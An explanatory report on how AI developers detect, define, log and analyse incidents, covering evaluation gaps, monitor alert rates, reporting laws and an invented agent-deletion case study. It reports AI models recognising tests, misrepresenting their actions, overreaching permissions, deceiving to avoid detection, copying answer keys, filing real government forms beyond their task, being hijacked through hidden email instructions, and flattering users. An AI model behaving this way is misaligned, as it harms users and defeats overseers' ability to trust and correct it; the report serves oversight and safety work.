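# Incident logs, user feedback and outside evaluators in AI companies' safety work

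## Three ways an AI company learns that something has gone wrong

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When one of their models misbehaves, they can find out in three ways. Their staff watch the model with the help of automated monitors. Members of the public who use the model sometimes complain about it. Outside organisations also test it, usually with the company's permission.

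### Before and after release

A model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and uses them to produce new output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides the development of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Next they post-train the model, refining its behaviour with further examples and with rewards for good answers. In the fourth stage they combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web search and filters against harmful requests, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. They then deploy the system, either inside the company or to the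 public. Finally, they monitor and update it for as long as people use it.

Many current AI systems work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a code shell or a browser. If a chatbot recommends deleting the wrong file, the user can still decide not to, but an agent may already have deleted it.

Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations, which systematically measure what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from before February 2025. In some of its tests, a model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. In others, an agent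 is given a practical task, such as finding a hidden string of text on a target computer. AISI also compares people who have an AI system's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

In red teaming, automated attackers or people with relevant expertise act as adversaries and look for inputs that make the model fail. They change their approach as they learn, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. Red teaming takes a lot of human effort, so its coverage is limited, and AISI usually tried each scenario only once.

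When a developer releases a model, it commonly publishes a system card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and what it found.

### Why testing before release misses things

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in the world, and they trace it to several causes. Many benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Good scores also predict real behaviour poorly. In one study they cite, researchers tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. General-purpose models also have so many uses that testers cannot anticipate every way one might fail.

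Models can also often tell tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified conventional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real conversations. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. To address this, OpenAI replays recent conversations with an older model, removing the old reply and having the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, about the same rate as for real conversations.

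Half of OpenAI's predictions from the replays fell within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later saw in real use, but some were far off. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2 after release, 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live product, which better engineering could probably reduce.

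### What each source can observe

Staff have the widest view. They can read logs of what people asked and what the model did, follow training runs as they happen, and work with models that nobody outside the company has seen. No team could read all the logs, so automated monitors do most of the first pass. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers. Fast classifiers screen requests and replies as they go through. Slower, more thorough ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and a further set searches stored logs at intervals for patterns that a quick check would miss. People then have to sort the alerts, which become more numerous as the systems grow.

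Automated monitors can miss harm that occurs after a conversation ends, and more computing power does not fix this. If someone follows a model's bad medical advice and falls ill the next week, the conversation log may not show it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may include the provider's own engineers, so customers may have reported a smaller share, and not all faults in a cloud service are faults in a model's behaviour. Still, the figure shows that automated detection missed more than a third of the problems, even though companies have strong commercial reasons to catch them.

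Users know what they wanted, whether the answer was true and what happened afterwards, all of which the logs leave out. They also bring a wider range of situations than any test team could invent. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026. But each user sees only a few conversations, and only with products already on the market. A user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether it was a fluke or the thousandth case that day. Many failures are also invisible to users. Someone who asks for a sum and gets the right total has little reason to complain that the model described its arithmetic as a web search.

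Outside evaluators use different methods from the developer's and have less to gain from a good result. AISI argued that independence gives their findings legitimacy, partly because they can choose which risks to examine. It also argued that they can build a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than the developer may manage alone. A government evaluator can draw on national security expertise as well. But AISI thought the science was too young for any outside test to certify a system as safe.

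Outside evaluators have something at stake too, even if they have less to gain. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, where they once had weeks. Researchers often work through a single connection that has usage caps and is shared with other testers.

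Outside evaluators also generally lack the real conversations that make replays so useful, because those conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data about how models behave is often available only to the companies that built them. Public collections of conversations can partly make up for this. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from one of them, WildChat, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Outside evaluators could still learn a good deal from estimates of that accuracy.

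### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

Suppose that a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and that the developer tests it on 10,000 prompts typical of real use. Write p for the chance of failure on one prompt, here 0.00001, and n for the number of prompts. The chance that a single prompt goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

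1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. Nine times out of ten the test comes back clean.

If the model is then released and the public holds 100 million conversations with it a day, the same failure occurs about 1,000 times daily. If one affected user in 1,000 reports it, the company receives about one report a day, and on more than a third of days it receives none. This reporting rate is an illustrative assumption. A real one would depend on how bad the failure was, whether users could recognise it and how easily they could find somewhere to report it.

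The volumes are not far-fetched. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also give a more general form of the calculation, in which every query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

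The refinement matters because risk is often concentrated in a small number of queries. A test that happens to omit them has a much smaller chance than 10% of finding the fault. Red teamers deliberately search for these queries, which makes them more likely to find the fault but gives little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not show that they are low. For example, if a developer tests 10,000 prompts and sees no failures, it can conclude only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 30,000 failures daily.

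Larger tests are more likely to catch rare failures, but a 95% chance of catching the once-in-100,000 failure takes about 300,000 prompts, and a person or program has to judge every answer. OpenAI's replays work at roughly this scale, and the company says they can detect failures as rare as one in 200,000 messages. It acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not turn up in a run of a million. In the example above, that rarer failure would still happen ten times a day, and users would report it about once every 100 days.

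Jones and colleagues try to predict failures from a relatively small set of test queries. They measure how close each query comes to producing the bad behaviour, even when it does not, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest to queries that nobody has asked yet. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide whether to worry, but it is too coarse for estimating how many people a failure would affect.

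### A fault in a model that nobody outside has used

A company has fewer ways to learn of a fault before a model is released. Suppose it has trained a new agent and given it only to its own engineers, and the agent occasionally exceeds the permissions they set. Customers can't report the fault, however serious, because they haven't used the agent. Outside evaluators may not have seen it either, if they get access only in the last days before release. In that case, the company has to rely on its staff and monitors to detect the fault.

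Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post that Axios quoted that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with the wrong aims could do damage during training or internal testing. Apollo would presumably do some of the earlier testing that this view implies, but at least one real event supports his argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a safety test.

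Use inside the company also produces far fewer runs than public use. To preview how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent for its own staff, OpenAI replayed 120,000 runs that employees had made with GPT-5.4. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would appear about once in a set of that size, and there is a 30% chance that it would not appear at all. A single run can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the failure might be deep inside a long record. If staff notice something odd in an unreleased model, that may be the only evidence of the problem before launch.

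### From warning to fix

A warning lowers risk only if people notice it, record it, understand it, escalate it, act on it and check that the action worked. The single daily report about dangerous advice shows how much can go wrong during these steps.

First, somebody must notice that the message describes a real failure rather than another complaint about tone. Then they must record it in enough detail for a colleague to use, so that nobody mistakes a later report of the same problem for the first. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping both technical context, such as what the user asked, what the system did and what permissions it had, and organisational context, such as recent changes to safeguards and who approved them.

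To understand the report, an investigator has to reproduce the failure and estimate how widespread it is. Because risk is concentrated in particular queries, running the user's own prompt several hundred times is more likely to reproduce the failure than trying new ones. The investigator also has to recognise that one report may represent 1,000 cases, even though a single email can seem minor. Escalation takes the matter to someone who can withdraw a feature or delay a release, since the person who reads user feedback rarely has that authority. The decision-maker must then act, perhaps by retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting what an agent may do.

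It is hard to check whether a fix has worked when the failure was rare to begin with. Even if the fix did nothing, the company would go three days without a report about 5% of the time. A longer silence could mean that the failure has stopped or that the users who used to report it have given up.

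## What counts as an incident, a near miss and a flaw

Whoever reads the daily report about dangerous advice has to decide how to classify it. The company may have to report an incident to a government within days, whereas an engineer may not get to a flaw until next month.

### From flaw to harm

A flaw is a repeatable weakness in a model or product, whether or not it has caused trouble. Near misses and incidents are events that happen at a particular time. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) place these events in a sequence that starts with a hazard, their word for a condition of the system that could lead to harm. A hazard combined with an outside environment in which it could matter is what they call a situation. A situation can become either a near miss, in which harm was possible but did not happen, or a harm event.

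Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files outside the folder it has permission to change. That tendency is a flaw, even when the agent is running on an empty test machine. A customer then connects the agent to a drive that holds payroll records, and the agent tries to delete them. If the drive blocks the command, or the customer happens to have a backup, the event is a near miss. If the records are permanently lost, it is an incident with harm.

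The refused command and the case where the customer happened to have a copy are both near misses, but a company should draw different lessons from them because a safeguard worked only in the first case. In the second, only luck prevented the loss, and the next customer may not have a copy.

The border between a near miss and an incident is less settled. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while many legal definitions require harm. A company can also define an incident by the agent's conduct. The refused deletion would then qualify, because the agent exceeded its permissions. The same event can therefore be an incident in the company's log but not under the law. An incident also doesn't have to involve a flaw in the model. If an engineer gives an agent the wrong permissions, the agent can do a lot of damage while working as its makers intended.

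### How the main definitions differ

The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, has one of the loosest definitions of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. This definition includes near misses, and because the event need only be alleged, the editors can accept a case before anyone has proved what the system did.

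The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm. The harm must be one of four kinds: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. There is no minimum severity, so a delivery robot scratching a parked car is an incident. If the robot stopped an inch short of a child, that would not count, because no harm occurred.

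The EU AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident", which also requires that something has already gone wrong. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Act sets no such threshold for breaches of the EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights.

California's law is narrower still. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

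1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

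"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

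Only the fourth kind can occur without harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights does not meet the first definition if nobody has yet been hurt. If an agent breaks into another company and destroys $10 million of equipment without injuring anyone, the incident probably does not meet any of the first three. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

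The fourth kind covers only deception aimed at the developer, so a model that misleads only a customer does not qualify. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and in practice the company will usually decide whether its own model's behaviour does so.

Two other states copied this definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopted it in place of an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same four parts. A company can therefore apply one test in all three states, but the other two now share any gap in California's definition.

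### Deadlines and what is in force

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 is in force in December 2026. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) start on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same date for most of the Illinois act, which the governor signed in July.

The EU has a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can fine model makers from August 2026. The deadlines below come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

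| Rule | First report | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Optional amendments | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Optional amendments | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (engrossed text) | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Optional amendments | Signed; most provisions start January 1, 2027 |
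| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Updates every 4 weeks until resolution; final report within 60 days after it | Applies to signatories |

Under the state laws, 24-hour reports go to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, and reports with longer deadlines go to a designated state office. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the law does not specify when a suspicion becomes a discovery. In New York and Illinois, learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

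California's form covers only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Signatories of the EU Code must supply much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. Few companies could finish all of that in two days, which is presumably why the Code provides for updates and a final report.

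Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the companies' reports, through a portal described in the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's first report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, so outsiders currently have little official data on how many events meet the shared definition.

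Federal policy is still developing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put a defence official in charge of designing a way to do so. Three federal agencies published incident practices the next day, but these are voluntary. If a federal standard equivalent to their own rules appears, New York and Illinois can let companies comply with the state rule by following the federal one.

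California may also widen its own rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order emergency shutdowns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how to triage incident information as a choice the state has yet to make.

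### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines them by their timing, direction and purpose. Reporting an incident to a state office, for example, does not by itself stop an agent that is still deleting files.

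Incident response happens in real time. In the payroll example, staff would cut off the agent's access, restore what they could and work out whether other customers were at risk. Incident reporting comes afterwards and goes only from the company to an authority, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is continuous and goes in many directions. The company might warn other developers about the fault, hoping they will share similar warnings in future.

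The Forum argues that companies should generally share near misses and other early warnings voluntarily. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum expects companies to share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that such a duty does not provide the staff or plans needed to respond.

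The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so unsurprisingly they favour narrow duties and voluntary channels. The distinction is still useful, because a law can require a report within 72 hours without specifying who can switch the agent off outside working hours.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

The legal definitions mostly depend on what happened to people and property, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* goes by what the agent did. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, whether or not harm resulted.

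METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. A case can involve one without the other, as when an agent openly uses a password nobody gave it, or stays within its task but fakes the result.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier, scoring overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

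In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs in these cases, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. But an agent that had successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in a list of documented incidents, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe events that companies missed or did not disclose.

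The cases came from three places. METR took 18 from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that METR was assessing in early 2026 shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic may have published more detail than OpenAI, so the gap between their counts doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more often.

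### Hard cases

Suppose an agent finds the answer key during a coding test and copies from it. The testers notice, and no harm follows. The OECD and EU definitions exclude this event, and it would hardly qualify as a "near harm" for the AI Incident Database. SB 53's exemption covers tests designed to provoke deception, so it would not apply here, but copying an answer key hardly demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. METR would count the event. In Wei and Heim's scheme, it is most naturally evidence of a flaw.

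A developer still has good reason to log it as an incident. If the testers had not noticed, the developer would have had a false score and might have relied on it when deciding whether to release the model.

Hoefer describes an episode that is harder to dismiss, because the model reached a real government website. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. On these facts, the episode doesn't seem to fit any of SB 53's four categories, yet the model had plainly gone beyond its task. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

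Those applications could be counted as one incident or as twenty. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count a recurring failure as an open problem, and how the law applies can depend on the answer. Suppose a fault leads unsupervised agents in 100,000 separate deployments to take $20,000 each by false pretences, for a total loss of $2 billion. That total is well above SB 53's $1 billion threshold if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft is far below it if they are counted separately. The OECD's wording suits such cases better because it includes a "series of events".

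For its own purposes, the company should record the flaw once and count its occurrences separately. The dangerous advice from the earlier example would then be one flaw with about 1,000 occurrences a day. Logging every occurrence as a new entry would make the log unusable, but without the count the problem would look trivial.

Slight harm to many people is even harder to classify. A shopping assistant that tends to choose slightly overpriced products might cost ten million users a dollar each. The OECD sets no minimum for harm to property, so the $10 million loss could count as an incident. Under the EU definition, the answer depends largely on whether "serious" refers to the harm to each victim or to the total harm. SB 53 would not apply, because the loss is too small and overcharging of this sort is not among the three kinds of conduct it covers.

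There is also no single moment when something goes wrong, so the company may have to rely on reports from the people affected. Wei and Heim point to pesticides, which can hurt both the people who spray them and consumers far away. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all help report the effects. Such a network can gather scattered cases if somebody notices each one, but a person who has overpaid by a dollar probably won't notice. The company would do better to measure the average overpayment and open an incident when it passes a set level.

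### How wide a company's own definition should be

These cases are a fairly strong reason for companies to define incidents more broadly than the law does. A company that logged only what SB 53 requires it to report would have an almost empty log until somebody was hurt. It would also struggle to comply, because investigators need a record of a model's deception to decide whether it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, and someone has to make that record before the answer is known. A 72-hour deadline leaves little time to reconstruct events that nobody wrote down.

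Companies can also learn from near misses without anyone being hurt. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries formally collect them as part of detection, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The law may not fill this gap because, as Wei and Heim note, few reporting systems manage both to support learning and to hold companies to account. People report less freely when a fine may follow, and fear of liability may also discourage companies from recording too much.

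The main objection to broad definitions is that they make serious events easier to miss. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if mandatory reporting to governments uses too broad a definition, officials receive so many reports that they overlook the ones that call for action. The Forum adds that if the definition is too vague, companies interpret it differently and nobody can compare the results. Broad definitions can also overwhelm a company's own staff, because each extra category of event gives them more alerts to check.

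The objection applies more strongly to a broad duty to report than to a broad internal record. A company can record an event without alerting anyone senior. Most entries can stay at a low severity level, and only a few need to reach someone who can halt a release. Reviewers will sometimes assign a serious event the wrong level, but they can correct it later if the event was recorded.

METR chose 18 cases for its catalogue from more than 100 instances of cheating. This kept the list short enough to study, but readers can't tell from it which kinds of cheating are most common. A developer could write up the worst cases in full and record each of the others in one line.

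## How an internal incident log works

An incident log is usually a database of tickets, one for each event, which staff update until they have fixed the problem. Large software companies keep such logs for outages and bugs. An AI developer can use much of the same method, but it also has to record how its agents behaved.

### One event from detection to closure

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI developer's coding agent. At 14:10 on a Tuesday, an engineer at the shop asks the agent to clear out old test data before a demonstration. The agent reads a settings file to find the database, but the file points to the live database instead of the test copy. The agent deletes 12,000 customer orders and tells the engineer that the test data is gone.

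One of the developer's monitors re-examines finished sessions, and at 14:25 it flags this one because the agent ran a destructive command on a busy database. The alert sits unopened in a queue until 14:50, when the shop emails to complain that its orders have vanished. The reviewer on duty should put the alert and the email in a single record. If they were in separate records, two teams might each assume that the other was handling the problem.

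Opening the record mostly means preserving evidence. The reviewer gives the event a number, notes the times and stops the automatic deletion of the session's logs. Much of the information entered at this stage is guesswork, so Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Without these labels, someone reading the record a week later can easily mistake a guess from the first hour for a fact.

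In triage, the reviewer decides whether the event is real, how severe it is and who should handle it. This deletion is clearly real, but its severity is harder to judge because the shop may have a backup. The same agent is also working for thousands of other customers, some of whom may have equally misleading settings files. The risk of more deletions justifies a high severity level even if the shop recovers everything.

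If the level is high, the reviewer must call an incident lead, who can restrict the agent for every customer. The lead has to decide whether to do so before anyone knows the cause. Waiting risks another unwanted deletion, but restricting the agent will interrupt customers who use it to delete things intentionally. Either way, the record should include the decision, the time and the reasons.

At 15:20 the lead makes the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes any database records. Engineers help the shop restore the previous midnight's backup, which leaves 14 hours of orders missing. Teams normally contain an incident before they understand it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the high-severity incidents in the study, but engineers resolved only 7.6%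 by changing code. They more often went back to an earlier version (15.2%) or improvised a fix (22.4%), because these were quicker.

Root-cause analysis takes longer, perhaps several days. It should produce a short list of corrective actions, each with an owner, a deadline and a test. In this case, one engineer might make the agent's software check whether a database is live, while another changes the default permissions for new customers so that the agent has read-only access.

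The record should stay open until someone other than the owner has confirmed that the fix works, even if it is tempting to close it once the incident is contained and the customer has stopped complaining. The company could run the original task 300 times in a copy of the shop's environment. If the agent never deletes live data, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that setting is below 1%, and it can keep the task as a test for future models. Minor incidents can linger. At Microsoft, low-severity incidents took much longer to resolve than more serious ones because engineers left them open.

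### What a record should contain

Investigators rarely know at the start which details will matter. The table lists the main fields for an incident involving an agent. In the table, the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and scaffolding is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.

| Field | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|
| Times of the event, detection, containment and final fix | It can't tell how long the harm lasted or how slowly it responded |
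| Exact model version and settings | Investigators can't reproduce the behaviour or tell whether an update caused it |
| System prompt and scaffolding version | A fault in the surrounding code may look like a fault in the model |
| Permissions and tools | Nobody can tell whether the agent broke a limit or never had one |
| User's prompts | Nobody can tell whether the user asked for the harmful action |
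| Tool calls and their results | Investigators have to rely on the agent's own account, which in this case was false |
| Chain of thought | A mistake is harder to distinguish from a deliberate breach |
| Who or what noticed | The company can't measure what its monitors miss |
| Severity level, with reasons | Later reviewers can't distinguish a considered judgement from a default |
| Decisions, with names and times | Nobody can establish whether a person with the power to act knew in time |
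| Corrective actions, owners and checks | Fixes lapse when staff change jobs |
| Links to similar events | A widespread flaw looks like a series of accidents |

Even a simple field such as the end date can be ambiguous. The shop's incident could have ended when the lead restricted the agent, when the shop restored its orders or when the developer released a permanent fix. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date without defining it. A company can avoid the problem by logging all three times.

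Sidhu and colleagues also recommend storing records so that any unauthorised change is detectable, and logging who views them. Without these protections, an investigator can't rule out that someone altered the record afterwards.

An older problem is that logs expire. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept prompts and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies would normally store nothing. If the online shop had such an agreement, the developer would have to leave blank the fields for prompts, tool calls and chain of thought. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't help if the logs expired before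 anyone recognised the incident.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company extends when it needs to investigate. They also suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Longer retention increases the risk to privacy, because the logs may contain a customer's confidential data and can be stolen for as long as they are kept. Removing names reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining data.

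The developer does not have all of the evidence. The misleading settings file and the list of accounts the shop let the agent use are on the shop's computer. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers ask users to volunteer such information, as many software makers do when a program crashes.

### Tracing the causes of the deletion

Ezell and colleagues adapt their method of analysis from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's error through working conditions and supervision to the organisation's practices. They propose three groups of causes for incidents involving AI agents.

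System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data, the feedback that shaped the model, the developer's methods for adjusting it, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors arise from the other two groups and are the failures closest to the incident. An agent may fail to notice something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose a bad course of action (decision-making) or carry out a good one badly (action execution). The word "cognitive" describes the agent's visible behaviour and does not imply a mind like a person's.

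The contextual factors in the shop's case were the engineer's vague request, the incorrect settings file and the agent's password, which worked on the live database although the task required access only to the test copy.

The type of cognitive error depends on what the log contains. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the database must be the test copy because the settings file pointed there, it made an error of understanding, since it drew a conclusion from a false assumption. If it never looked at the dates on the orders, it also made an error of observation. If it recognised the orders as live and deleted them anyway, it made an error of decision-making, which is a far more serious problem for the developer.

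One system factor was the scaffolding, which let the agent run an irreversible command without asking anyone. Training may have contributed too, perhaps by rewarding the agent more for finishing tasks than for asking questions. Investigators could test this hypothesis by giving the same task to earlier versions of the model.

Sorting causes this way helps show who can fix each one. The shop can correct its settings file and restrict the password, while the developer can add a confirmation step and change the training. If the developer only recorded "model error" and retrained the model, the shop's next agent would still get the same password and misleading file.

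Ezell and colleagues also match each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and tool details can point to contextual factors, while scaffolding logs and lists of recent changes can point to system factors. Chains of thought and records of the agent's actions can help identify all three groups of causes. But a chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning that produced an action, so investigators should check it by experiment. For example, they could correct the settings file, run the task again and see whether the agent still deletes live data.

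In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the assistant reveal private information. From public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could name likely causes in each group, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to detect that the hidden instructions were untrustworthy or had detected this and followed them anyway. Microsoft might need different fixes for the two failures, and only someone with the logs could tell which had occurred.

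Even a developer with full access may not be sure what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem.

The framework is a good source of hypotheses, though Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion. It also focuses on the agent and its surroundings, so it can help explain why the agent deleted the orders, but not why nobody opened the alert for 25 minutes.

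### Two thousand false alarms a week

One likely reason for the delay is that the reviewer had too many other alerts to read. Suppose that customers run 2 million agent sessions a week and that 20 of them are serious. A monitor catches 90% of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each week it raises

0.9 × 20 = 18 true alarms, and

0.001 × 1,999,980 ≈ 2,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the monitor correctly passes 99.9% of harmless sessions. Harmless sessions are so much more common than serious ones that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. The monitor also misses two serious sessions. At ten minutes each, the 2,018 alerts take about 340 hours to review, which is more than eight people's full-time work.

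Alert fatigue adds to the staffing problem, because someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one. The table compares some ways to reduce reviewers' workload. Its assumptions are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own rates.

| Approach | Assumption | Serious sessions found | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 2,000 | 336 hours |
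| Stricter threshold | Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 14 | 1,000 | 169 hours |
| Second model checks each alert | Keeps 95% of true alarms, dismisses 90% of false ones | 17 | 200 | 36 hours |
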